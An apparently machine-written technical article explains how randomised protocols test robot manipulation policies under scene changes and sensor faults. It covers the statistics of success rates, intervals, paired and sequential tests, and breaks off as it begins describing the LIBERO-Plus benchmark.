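# Testing robot manipulation policies under occlusion, dropped frames and sensor noise: what randomised protocols measure

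## How manipulation policies work and what a randomised test varies

Robot manipulation is the use of an arm, hand or gripper to grasp, move and rearrange objects. In much current research, a policy controls the robot. A policy is a learned program that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own state and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" into robot motions. Because it learns from examples, researchers can't tell from its code where it will work, so they have to test it. They set up a task, let the policy attempt it, reset the scene and repeat, randomly changing conditions such as object positions, lighting or camera input between attempts. One attempt, from reset to success, failure or time limit, is a trial, and the share of trials that meet the task's success criterion is the success rate. The meaning of a success rate depends on the information that reaches the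 policy and on what the testers chose to vary.

### The control loop

The policy and the robot form a closed loop. The policy receives images from one or more cameras, the instruction, and proprioception, which is the robot's readings of its own joint positions and gripper state. Commonly, a scene camera views the whole workspace and a wrist camera sits on the arm near the gripper. The policy then outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of motions planned from one observation. The robot executes the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the policy plans again. *ResWAM* (2026), a paper on a new policy design, describes this cycle.

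Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ combines the images, instruction and proprioception at time t, and Aₜ is a chunk of H future motions. In *From VLM Planners to Robotic Agents* (2026), the policy for the Franka arm received a front image, a wrist image, the robot's state and a text prompt. Each chunk held 20 steps of eight numbers (seven joint targets and one gripper command).

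Chunks reduce compounding error, the build-up of small mistakes over many successive decisions. They also give a slow network time to compute. According to Kadam and Parsa, the policy π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, needs 73 milliseconds per chunk on a desktop graphics card and controls robots at up to 50 motions per second. However, the robot doesn't respond to new observations during a chunk unless the system replans early. At 50 motions per second, a 20-step chunk lasts 0.4 seconds, and if an object slips in that time, the robot still carries out the remaining motions as planned.

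### Types of policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and learns from robot demonstrations to output motions directly. Google DeepMind introduced the name in 2023 with RT-2, which wrote motions as text tokens. Many newer VLAs instead attach a module that generates smooth, continuous motions, and most have three to seven billion parameters. OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 appear in many robustness tests. A VLA learns a lot about language and object categories from web data, but it learns about physics mainly from the robot data.

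A world-action model (WAM) learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. Most WAMs start from a model trained to generate video. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) explains that the prediction can help to select an action, train the policy, or work out which motion would bring about the predicted change. According to *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026), DreamZero generates future frames while the robot works, whereas Fast-WAM predicts video only during training and afterwards outputs only motions. In a design like DreamZero, a bad camera image can therefore spoil the predicted future as well as the motion. DreamZero does replace its predicted frames with real camera images after each chunk, though, so its own errors do not accumulate.

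A language-model controller is a general-purpose language model that controls a robot by writing code or calling tools. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an interface to real robot arms without training it for the tasks. The model requests images, writes programs that locate objects and compute gripper positions, sends the targets to a conventional motion controller, and reads the outcome before its next step. It succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task configurations, with five or ten trials in each. It was slow. Successful trials took an average of 11 minutes for throwing an object at a target and 51 minutes for one version of towel folding. A variant that grouped several steps into one request cut the average time by more than half on the five configurations where the team tried it.

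Two months earlier, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that language models completed between 0 and 5.5% of attempts on simulated kitchen tasks when they issued every hand movement themselves. The two studies used different models, interfaces and tasks, so the much higher success rate in the later one has no single explanation, but the interface clearly matters a lot. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) distinguishes systems by when the model makes its decisions: at every motion command, once in a program written beforehand, or between calls to tools that each carry out a complete motion. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models that control robots through code and found that success fell as the testers removed ready-made functions written by people. A language-model controller's score therefore reflects both the model and its tools.

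### Partial observability

Camera images and joint readings often leave out something the task depends on. This is called partial observability, and it happens even in ordinary grasps. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* that the robot's own gripper can block the camera's view of the object.

The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process. It has a hidden state s, which contains everything about the scene and the robot that matters for what happens next. An action a moves the state to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The robot never receives the state itself, only an observation o, which occurs with probability O(o | s). The belief b(s) is the probability of each possible state given all the observations and actions so far. After an action a and a new observation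 o′, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state, and the first factor gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. The result is then rescaled so that the probabilities add to one.

Suppose a cube is behind one of two identical boxes, out of the scene camera's view. The hidden state is "left" or "right", each with probability 0.5 at first. The arm moves its wrist camera behind the left box, where the image would show the cube nine times in ten if it were there. The image shows no cube, so the probability of "left" drops to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.09, and the arm should try the right box.

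But if the arm first returns to its starting position, the scene camera shows the same two boxes as before. A policy that uses only the latest images and proprioception then has the same input as at the start, so it has the same chance of searching behind the left box again. Training cannot remove this limit, as an easier version of the task shows. The cube is visible at first, and a person then slides a box in front of it. Suppose the cube is on the left in half the trials and on the right in the other half, and the robot gets one reach. A policy that uses only the latest input and reaches left with probability p succeeds with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% for every p. A policy that keeps the earlier image can in principle succeed every time.

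Most VLAs nevertheless use only the current time step. Kadam and Parsa give two reasons: long histories take a lot of computation to process, and a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. In physical trials, policies without memory do poorly on tasks that require it. *AR-VLA* (2026) describes a task similar to the box example, in which a robot covers a battery with a cup and must then stack a second cup on the correct one, although no camera shows the battery any longer. In *Remember what you did?* (2026), every policy without memory scored 0 out of 10 on each of three real-robot tasks, while a policy with memory scored 7 out of 10 on each. On a fourth task, finding the right slot for a peg, some policies without memory succeeded, but only when their first guess was correct, because they had no record of the slots they had already tried. *EvoMem-VLA*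 (2026) reports a similar gap, 5.0% for π0.5 and 83.8% for a policy with memory, on four other tasks, which include identifying toy ducks after the robot has covered them.

Researchers designed these tasks to make the latest image ambiguous. The results confirm the argument about the boxes, but they don't show how often this ambiguity arises in everyday tasks. Language-model controllers differ because they can normally still use the conversation, earlier tool results and saved files when choosing their next step.

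### What a randomised protocol measures

In a randomised protocol, the tester first chooses a distribution D over configurations. A configuration x fixes everything the test controls, such as the objects, their positions, the lighting, the instruction and the condition of the cameras. For each trial the tester draws an x from D, runs the policy π and records 1 for success or 0 for failure. The target quantity is

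J(π, D) = the average of success(π, x) over x drawn from D

where success(π, x) is the probability that the policy succeeds in configuration x. It is a probability because one starting point can lead to different endings: many policies choose their motions partly at random, and physical contacts never repeat exactly. A success rate from a limited number of trials is only an estimate of J, and a rough one after ten or twenty.

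Whether an attempt is scored 1 or 0 also depends on the time limit and on who or what judges the outcome. A simulator can check object positions automatically. In the physical trials of Jia and colleagues, people judged the result, and the limit was 120 minutes. The model's completion signal ended an attempt but did not determine its score. Some of the successes would have counted as failures under a shorter limit.

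J belongs to the policy and the distribution together. Imagine a policy that succeeds in 95% of trials when the target is in full view and in 45% when something partly hides it. Two testers choose different mixtures:

- D₁, with 90% full view and 10% partly hidden: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%
- D₂, with 30% full view and 70% partly hidden: 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 45% = 60%

Both testers are right about the same policy. Without a description of D, a reader cannot tell whether two published success rates differ because of the policies or the mixtures.

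An average also differs from a worst case, which is the lowest value of success(π, x) over all the configurations the tester allows. In the example above, the worst case is 45% under either mixture. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a simulated benchmark of how policies cope with faulty images and altered scenes, adds six types of distractor, an extra object meant to mislead the policy. π0.5 averaged 70.9% over the six types. It scored between 88% and 94% when the distractor resembled the target in category, colour, shape or function, but 22.25% when the distractor stood in the target's usual place. Giving each type equal weight in the average is itself a choice of D; over the four look-alike types alone, the average would be 91.8%.

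A warehouse operator who knows how often each situation occurs wants the average over that mixture. Someone worried about a rare but damaging failure needs the worst case, and random draws are a poor way to find it. If a configuration makes up 1% of D, a run of 20 trials misses it about 82% of the time.

### Changing the scene, changing the images

Everything a tester varies is either a scene variation or an observation fault. A scene variation changes the state s by changing the physical or simulated scene, such as the lighting or an object's identity or position. An observation fault leaves the scene the same but changes what the policy receives, and so alters O(o | s). For example, the wrist camera's image may turn black, freeze or arrive late. The two can look alike on a screen. A real box placed in front of a mug is a scene variation, because the arm can collide with it or move the wrist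 camera to see around it. If a black rectangle is painted over the mug in the camera image instead, the path to the mug is still clear, so this is an observation fault.

When a tester moves the mug, the old motion misses it, so success is evidence that the policy found the new position. The old motion still works if the tester only blacks out the mug in the image, so a policy that has memorised where the mug usually stands can pass without using the image at all. For this reason, *LIBERO-VPro* treats success with masked objects as a diagnostic result, which may reflect memorised positions as easily as robustness.

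Testers must also decide whether to vary one factor at a time or all of them together. *LIBERO-VPro* applies each condition separately, so testers can attribute a loss in success (the clean success rate minus the perturbed one) to a particular cause. With a distractor in the target's usual place, π0.5's success rate fell from 97.2% to 22.25%, a loss of 75 percentage points. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) varies several factors together. Language models control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks, practise each task five times, and are then tested in ten new scenes where the room, the lighting and the task details all differ. This is closer to moving a robot into a new building, but testers cannot tell which change caused a failure.

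Testing factors separately can miss failures that need two changes at once. For example, a policy might find a mug by either its colour or its usual position. It would still find the mug if only one of these changed, but would fail if the mug were both repainted and moved. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, however. With five factors at four levels each, a clean condition plus every single change makes 16 conditions, while the full grid has 1,024. The usual compromise is to draw conditions at random from the grid, which tests some combinations without testing them all.

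### The LIBERO benchmark

Many simulated experiments on manipulation policies use LIBERO, a benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots learn one task after another without forgetting. A simulated Franka arm carries out household tasks from written instructions. Each task has a distribution of starting states and a goal made up of logical conditions, such as "the bowl is on the plate". A trial ends in success once all the conditions are true in the simulator. People steered the simulated arm to record 50 demonstrations of each task.

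The full collection has 130 tasks. Policy tests mostly use 40 of them, in four suites of ten:

| Suite | What differs between its tasks |
|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the target stands: the robot must put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and only location tells them apart |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object the robot must pick up and place |
| LIBERO-Goal | What the robot must do with the same objects in the same layout |
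| LIBERO-Long | Objects and skills together, in longer tasks |

The other 90 are shorter tasks, which Liu and colleagues set aside for pretraining. The benchmark has since become a general test for policies trained on its demonstrations, and scores are now close to the maximum. Kadam and Parsa list results from 97.1% to 98.6% for four recent VLAs. Standard LIBERO has a narrow D, with test scenes that closely resemble the demonstrations. Newer benchmarks, including LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-VPro, start from the same tasks and widen the distribution.

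## What a given number of trials can show

The policy's true success rate p for the tested distribution is what the previous section called J(π, D). If the trials are independent and the policy succeeds in s of n trials, the observed rate p̂ = s/n estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical size of the estimate's random error. For a true rate of 50% and ten trials, the standard error is 16 percentage points.

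Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on learned policies for multi-fingered robot hands. In the 39 papers that give the number of physical trials behind each success rate, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Another 19 papers report physical experiments without giving the number of trials.

### The interval around one success rate

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with a result. The simplest version, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, breaks down in small samples. After ten successes in ten trials its width is zero, as if the policy could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every rate p that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from p itself:

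|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, about 95% of the intervals that testers calculate in this way contain the true rate.

| Trials | Half succeed | 80% succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 49–94% | 72–100% |
| 20 | 30–70% | 58–92% | 84–100% |
| 50 | 37–63% | 67–89% | 93–100% |
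| 100 | 40–60% | 71–87% | 96–100% |

Five successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate from 24% to 76%. Even a perfect score in 20 trials is consistent with a policy that fails about one time in six. Jia and colleagues tested their language-model controller with only five or ten trials per task configuration. Four successes in five trials would be consistent with a true success rate from 38% to 96%.

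The confidence interval narrows slowly as trials are added, because its width is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Abuelsamen calculates that in the worst case, a success rate of 50%, an interval of ±10 points takes 93 trials and one of ±5 points takes 381. High reliability also takes many trials to demonstrate. To rule out a true success rate below 99% at the 5% level, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

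### Separating two policies

A comparison has two uncertain rates. If policies A and B each get n trials, the standard error of the difference between their observed rates is

√([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/n)

The tester has to guard against two mistakes. One is to declare a difference between equally good policies, and the usual limit for this is a probability of 5%. The observed gap must then exceed 1.96 standard errors, calculated as if both policies had the average rate p̄. The other mistake is to miss a real difference. To detect it in 80% of experiments (a power of 80%), the true gap δ must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors:

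δ = 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) + 0.84 √([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/n)

Solving for n gives

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))]² / δ²

For true success rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives (1.96 √0.455 + 0.84 √0.45)² / 0.1², or about 356 trials per policy. With 20 trials per policy, the same test would detect the gap only about one time in ten. Larger gaps need far fewer trials because the formula divides by δ², so separating 50% from 70% takes 93 trials per policy.

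Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how much a policy's score varies between repeated tests on a physical robot. He scored 1,340 trials in which a low-cost arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. In twelve cases he tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten object placements, and the two scores differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average. Two blocks of ten must differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation. Scores of 2 and 8 give a p-value of 0.02 (the probability of a gap at least this large between equally good policies), and scores of 1 and 6 give 0.06.

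Cowling compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller policy trained from scratch, using 40 trials per policy at each amount of training data, enough to resolve gaps of about 25 percentage points. After 12 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 16 times and ACT only once, which is a clear difference. After 200 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 29 times and ACT 35 times, but a gap of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.16), so the result doesn't show whether one policy is better or the two are equally good.

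Ten trials can be enough to detect a very large effect. In the memory tests described in the previous section, a policy with memory scored 7 out of 10 on tasks where every policy without memory scored 0. Comparing its score with that of any one policy without memory gives a p-value of 0.003.

Testers should compare two policies' success rates directly instead of checking whether their intervals overlap. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) warns that two intervals can overlap even when a direct test finds a difference between the policies. For example, 50 and 65 successes in 100 trials each give overlapping intervals of 40–60% and 55–74%, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03.

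### Why robustness claims need more data

A loss in success is a difference between two rates, so it inherits the uncertainty of both. With independent trials, and with c for the clean condition and f for a fault, the variance of the estimated loss is

Var(L̂) = p_c(1 − p_c)/n_c + p_f(1 − p_f)/n_f

To claim that policy A is more robust than policy B, a tester has to compare two losses, which involves four success rates:

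Var(L̂_A − L̂_B) = Var(L̂_A) + Var(L̂_B)

Suppose each policy gets ten clean trials and ten with a frozen wrist camera:

| Policy | Clean | Frozen wrist camera | Loss in success | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/10 | 6/10 | 30 points | −6 to 66 points |
| B | 8/10 | 3/10 | 50 points | 12 to 88 points |

For A, the variance of the estimated drop in success rate is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4)/10 = 0.033, which gives a standard error of 18 points. For B, the variance is 0.037 and the standard error is 19 points. A seems more robust by 20 points, but the variance of that difference is 0.070, so the 95% interval is 20 ± 52 points. After 40 trials, the tester cannot tell which policy's success rate drops more. If the true rates match the observed ones, narrowing the interval to ±10 points takes 269 trials per cell, or 1,076 in total.

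The difference between two losses has four times the variance of a single success rate if all four cells have the same variance. Estimating that difference as precisely as a single success rate therefore takes four times as many trials in each of the four cells, or 16 times as many overall.

Even a large loss in one policy is hard to establish with common sample sizes. Abuelsamen considers a fall in success rate from 50% to 30%, with 40 trials in each condition. The perturbed rate is 0.60 times the clean rate, but the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.06, so the perturbation may have had no effect. Detecting such a fall with 80% power takes about 101 trials per condition. He recommends publishing both success rates alongside any measure of the decline. This matters because a policy that succeeds in 20% of clean trials cannot lose more than 20 points, however severe the fault.

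### Paired trials

Some starting positions are harder than others, so testing two policies from different randomly drawn positions adds noise to the comparison. In paired trials, both policies start from the same initial state and, in simulation, use the same random seed. On physical robots, the TRI LBM Team grouped trials into bundles in which every policy attempted the same starting arrangement, with the policies run in random order. Between attempts, the operator matched the scene to a reference image laid over the live camera view.

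McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. If the policies are equally good, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Five discordant pairs that all favour the same policy give 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06, and six give 0.03, so fewer than six discordant pairs cannot reach the 5% level.

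Cowling used the test to check whether averaging a network's weights during training improved π0.5. The version with averaging succeeded in 33 of 50 trials and the one without in 34. In nine pairs only the version with averaging succeeded, and in ten only the other version did, which gives a p-value of 1.0.

Pairing can also be used to measure one policy's loss in success between two conditions. Suppose policy A also succeeded with clean images from each of the six starting states where it succeeded with the frozen camera. The discordant pairs then split 3 to 0 in favour of clean images, and the standard error of the loss falls from 18 to 14 percentage points, but the p-value is still 0.25.

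The benefit depends on how often the paired outcomes differ. If d is the share of discordant pairs, the number of pairs for 80% power is

n = [1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²)]² / δ²

To separate success rates of 50% and 70%, this gives 57 pairs when d is 30% and 96 when d is 50%. Unrelated outcomes with these success rates would differ in 50% of pairs, so pairing them does not reduce the number of trials. Abuelsamen assumes d is 30%, which would reduce the total from 186 trials to 114, but he notes that the literature does not report d.

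Cowling's repeated tests suggest that the benefit of matching placements can be small. When he ran the same policy twice from the same placements, 40 of 120 outcomes changed. If placement had made no difference, about 44 would have changed. Matching placements would therefore have removed only about a tenth of the variance between two such runs. His task had just ten placements, all within the area the demonstrations covered, so a test with a wider range of difficulty could benefit more. Running paired trials close together also protects the comparison from slow changes in lighting or wear.

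### Testing many conditions

Testing more perturbed conditions makes a false alarm more likely. If none of ten perturbations has any effect and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 20 conditions it is 64%. The same applies to intervals. Abuelsamen gives the example of twelve methods on seven measures, where about four of the 84 intervals would miss the true value.

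The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For ten tests, each p-value must fall below 0.005. At that threshold, separating a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 605 trials per policy instead of 356.

The TRI LBM Team corrected for the number of policies it compared within each task, but not for the number of tasks. In simulation, it compared policies pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one with policies trained only on that one. Among 16 tasks with altered appearance, the fine-tuned policy did significantly worse on one, stacking plates from a rack, and the team found no systematic cause. With so many tasks, one such result could be due to chance. The fine-tuned policy also did significantly worse on one task in the unaltered scenes, turning a cup upside down. A possible explanation is visible in the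 videos, where the robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 trials.

The largest observed loss is usually due partly to bad luck, so it tends to shrink when the same condition is tested again. A tester can use a small number of trials to find the most damaging conditions, then measure those again with fresh trials. Abuelsamen proposes 40 trials per condition for ranking and 101 before claiming that a particular condition reduced success.

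How much to correct for running several tests depends on the claim. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compared two versions of a policy called Octo on three simulated tasks. To show that one version was better on every task, they tested each task at the 1% level, which kept the overall error below 3%. This was stricter than necessary, because the claim requires all three tests to succeed and so its error rate cannot exceed that of a single test. The correction would be needed to claim that one version is better on *at least one* task.

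### Objects, tasks and training runs

The formulas so far assume independent trials. Twenty attempts with the same mug are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about mugs, because anything difficult about that mug affects all of them. Suppose a tester draws K objects at random and runs m trials with each. The variance of the average success rate is then

σ_b²/K + σ_w²/(K × m)

Here σ_b² is the variance in true success rate between objects, and σ_w² is the average variance of a single trial within an object. More trials with the same objects reduce only the σ_w² term.

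For example, a policy might succeed 90% of the time with half of all mugs and 30% with the other half, an average of 60%. Then σ_b² = 0.09 and σ_w² = 0.15. The tester can spend 100 trials in several ways:

| Mugs | Trials per mug | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 14 points |
| 20 | 5 | 8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

For 100 trials, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 5 points regardless of how many mugs are used, but this is correct only if each trial uses a different mug. With five mugs, even an unlimited number of trials leaves a standard error of 13 points.

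For this reason, Abuelsamen counts objects instead of trials when a paper claims that a policy works with unseen objects. He calculates that an interval of ±10 points requires about 93 objects. This figure is cautious because it treats each object as a single success or failure. Half of the 40 surveyed papers that report results on unseen objects used ten objects or fewer. The objects must also be representative of the population in the claim. Testing 100 mugs selected to fit a laboratory's gripper does not support a conclusion about mugs in general. The same reasoning applies to new tasks, rooms and robots.

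Trials also cluster by training run, because random choices in training can produce policies of different quality from the same method and data. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy, which generates motions by gradually removing noise, twice on the same 100 demonstrations. One version scored 6 out of 10, while the other scored 0 out of 10 and 0 again in a second test. Across training runs, the results for this policy varied three times as much as independent trials would. If that ratio holds, 30 trials provide about as much information on the training method as ten independent ones. For π0.5, he found no detectable difference between training runs.

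Comparing two trained policies supports a narrower conclusion than comparing two training methods. The TRI LBM Team's intervals apply only to the policies it tested and do not account for variation from training.

### Precise averages and uncertain tasks

A benchmark with 100 tasks and ten trials per task has 1,000 trials. The standard error of its average is at most √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points, which gives an interval of about ±3 points. The average is precise because the random errors of the tasks largely cancel. But each task has only ten trials, so a task with five successes has an interval from 24% to 76%. A ranking of the tasks by difficulty would mostly reflect chance wherever the true rates are close.

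That ±3 points also applies only to these 100 tasks. An interval for new tasks of the same kind has to account for the variation between tasks. With the success rates from the mug example, the interval would be ±2.4 points for the tested tasks and ±6.4 points for the population the tester drew them from.

Even with 200 simulated trials per task, policy and condition, the TRI LBM Team found significant differences on only some individual tasks. When the team combined all tasks, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better than the single-task one, both in ordinary scenes and in scenes with altered lighting, textures and cameras. On the 16 individual tasks that pretraining had covered, it was significantly better on only 3 in the ordinary scenes and on 10 in the altered scenes.

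The increase from 3 to 10 fits the team's conclusion that pretraining makes policies more robust, and the gap in the average also widened. The count alone is weaker evidence than it looks because a small change in a gap can move that gap across the significance threshold. A direct test would use all four success rates to compare the two losses in success rate. An average can also hide failures that matter to a user. On the cup-turning task, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of trials, far less often than the single-task policy.

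### Stopping early without misleading results

Testers often look at results while a test is still running. If two policies are equally good and a tester checks the p-value at five evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as it drops below 0.05, the overall false-positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%. The rate rises because each check is another chance to get a false positive. Adding trials to a finished test because the result was almost significant also raises the false-positive rate. In simulation, Snyder and colleagues found that the error rate of Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, exceeded the 5% limit when they repeated the test as results came in.

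A sequential test allows for these repeated looks. In STEP, the test that Snyder and colleagues developed, the tester fixes the maximum number of trials and the permitted error rate in advance. Rules then specify, for every combination of successes and trials so far, whether to continue or to declare one policy better. STEP divides the permitted 5% error rate evenly over all the stopping points. At each point, it lets as many combinations as possible end the test while keeping the accumulated risk of wrongly declaring one policy better within the total allotted up to that point. This limit has to hold whenever the policies are equally good, whatever their success rate. If the trials run out before a decision, the comparison is inconclusive.

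STEP saves the most trials when success rates differ widely. In a towel-folding task on a physical robot, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a version trained for longer succeeded in 92%. STEP would have settled the comparison after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. For one policy on two versions of a cleaning task, with success rates of 28% and 80%, it needed 8 to 13 trials per version.

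Policies with similar success rates still take many trials to compare. OpenVLA succeeded in 76% of 100 physical trials of putting a carrot on a plate, and Octo in 68%, but STEP reached no decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident answer would take up to about 500 trials per policy, and the fixed-sample formula above gives 493.

Another comparison in the same study shows how a study's design can shrink the effect it measures. Octo succeeded in 68% of trials when 20% of the scenes contained distractors, and in 59% when 40% did. STEP could not distinguish these rates either. The two sets of trials differ in only a fifth of their scenes, so the gap between their success rates is a fifth of the loss that distractors cause. If the 9-point gap was real, distractors lowered the success rate by about 45 points. A comparison of scenes with and without distractors would have detected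 such a loss with far fewer trials.

### What graded scores add

A success rate treats a robot that freezes at the start and one that drops the object just before the goal as equal failures. A graded score gives credit for intermediate steps. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, a sequential test for any score between 0 and 1. It keeps a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it updates X as follows:

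X_new = X_old × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

Here r₁ is the new policy's score and r₀ is the baseline's. The weight ξ, between 0 and 1, is calculated from earlier results before each pair of trials. For a 5% error rate, the tester stops and declares the new policy better once X reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

If the new policy is no better than the baseline, the average of r₁ − r₀ is zero or negative, so X does not grow on average, whatever the choice of ξ. By Ville's inequality, X then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check X after every pair without raising that chance.

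If ξ = 0.5 and each trial is scored as a success or failure, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, one in which only the baseline succeeds multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight straight wins for the new policy bring X to 25.6 and end the test. If both policies fail but the new one completes 90% of the steps and the baseline 40%, success-or-failure scoring leaves X unchanged, while graded scoring increases it by a quarter.

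*Beyond Binary Success* applied these tests to recorded data from five simulated and five physical comparisons by the TRI LBM Team. Each task had six to eight levels of partial credit. The totals include both policies and count an undecided comparison at its full number of trials:

| | Fixed number of trials | Sequential, success or failure (STEP) | Sequential, graded score (N-SCORE) |
|---|---|---|---|
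| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |

N-SCORE, the graded test, needed 70% fewer simulated trials and 43% fewer physical trials than the fixed plan. Compared with STEP, it needed 53% and 24% fewer. On one simulated task, sorting fruit, graded scores led to a decision after 18 trials per policy, compared with 77 when trials were scored only as success or failure. On the physical apple-cutting task, N-SCORE reached a decision after 29 trials per policy, while STEP had not reached one after 50. Two comparisons, one simulated and one physical, remained undecided under both tests.

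These tasks were complex and had low success rates, and many trials ended in partial progress. Graded scores would save fewer trials on a short task that the policy either completes or never starts. They also measure progress rather than completion, so one policy can score higher than another but finish less often. A user who needs the finished result should then prefer the policy with the lower graded score. The scores in these data weighted every step equally, although steps may differ in difficulty and importance. Fixing the scoring scheme in advance prevents testers from choosing one that favours their policy.

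Early stopping also tends to make the observed gap too large, because a lucky run of results makes a stop more likely. A Wilson interval then no longer contains the true rate 95% of the time. Abuelsamen recommends a confidence sequence instead, which is wider but stays valid at any stopping point. Sequential tests, like fixed-sample tests, assume independent trials, so they do not correct for the clusters described above.

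### The cost of physical trials

A small laboratory can run a few hundred trials of a short task. Cowling allowed 30 seconds per trial and 20 seconds to reset the scene, so his 1,340 trials took at most 19 hours, which he spread over 17 days. Abuelsamen's proposed protocol for two policies on three tasks needs 942 trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. At the upper end, the TRI LBM Team analysed 1,800 physical trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

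The language-model controller in the previous section averaged 51 minutes on one version of towel folding. At that speed, the 356 trials per policy needed to separate 60% from 70% would take about 300 hours per policy. Testers of such a slow system have time only for coarse comparisons unless they run several robots at once. Simulated trials can replace some of the physical ones, but only to the extent that simulated and real scores are correlated.

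How to divide a limited number of trials depends on the claim. Abuelsamen wants reviewers to value 57 paired trials on one task more than 20 unpaired trials on each of five tasks. That makes sense for deciding which policy is better at a particular task. For a claim about performance on new tasks, the variance formula implies that it is better to test more tasks with fewer trials on each. Researchers who are still developing a policy may reasonably accept ten trials if they are looking for an improvement from 10% to 80% and plan to confirm it later.

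More trials reduce random error but not mistakes in scoring. In Cowling's study, one person who knew which policy was running scored every trial. When he checked the scores against the recordings, he found errors in 27 of 1,340 trials, and correcting them reduced the number of successes from 473 to 463. A 2% error rate hardly matters when two policies differ by 40 points, but it matters a great deal when they score 97% and 98%.

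## Simulated tests that vary objects, positions, lighting and order

Researchers run most large tests of scene variation in simulation, where they can rebuild a scene thousands of times and change one thing in it. Each change is meant to keep a policy from succeeding through a shortcut that works only in familiar scenes, such as reaching for a remembered position.

### What each factor rules out

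| Factor | How testers draw it | Shortcut it rules out | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object identity | From a pool of objects, colours, textures and sizes, some of them absent from training | Recognising one familiar object | Less resemblance to the training objects |
| Placement | At random from an area around the usual position | Reaching for a remembered position | A larger area |
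| Distractors | A random selection of extra objects in random places | Grasping whatever is there, or following a path that was always clear | Closer resemblance to the target, or positions in the arm's way |
| Lighting | Random brightness, colour, direction and shadows | Relying on exact pixel colours | A wider range of each |
| Order | A random arrangement of objects, or a random sequence of steps | Always taking the leftmost object, or replaying one sequence | More objects or steps |

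The range that testers draw from can determine a policy's score. Suppose a policy has memorised one position, and its grasp still works if the object is up to 5 cm from there. If testers draw positions evenly from a circle with a radius of 5 cm centred on that position, the policy never fails. With a radius of 10 cm it succeeds in (5/10)² = 25% of trials, and with 20 cm in about 6%.

The location of distractors matters as much as their number. A distractor at the edge of the table tests only whether the policy picks the right object. A distractor in the arm's path also tests whether the policy avoids collisions. A distractor in the target's usual place tests whether the policy relies on position, and LIBERO-VPro's distractors reduced performance by far the most when placed there.

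Testers vary order less than any other factor, and none of the benchmarks in this section treats the sequence of steps as a separate factor. Standard LIBERO could not detect a wrong sequence in most tasks, because it checks only the goal conditions. If the required order of three steps were chosen at random for each trial, a policy that always repeated the same order would be right one time in six.

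### Seven changes, one at a time

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the LIBERO tasks along seven dimensions and tested ten VLAs:

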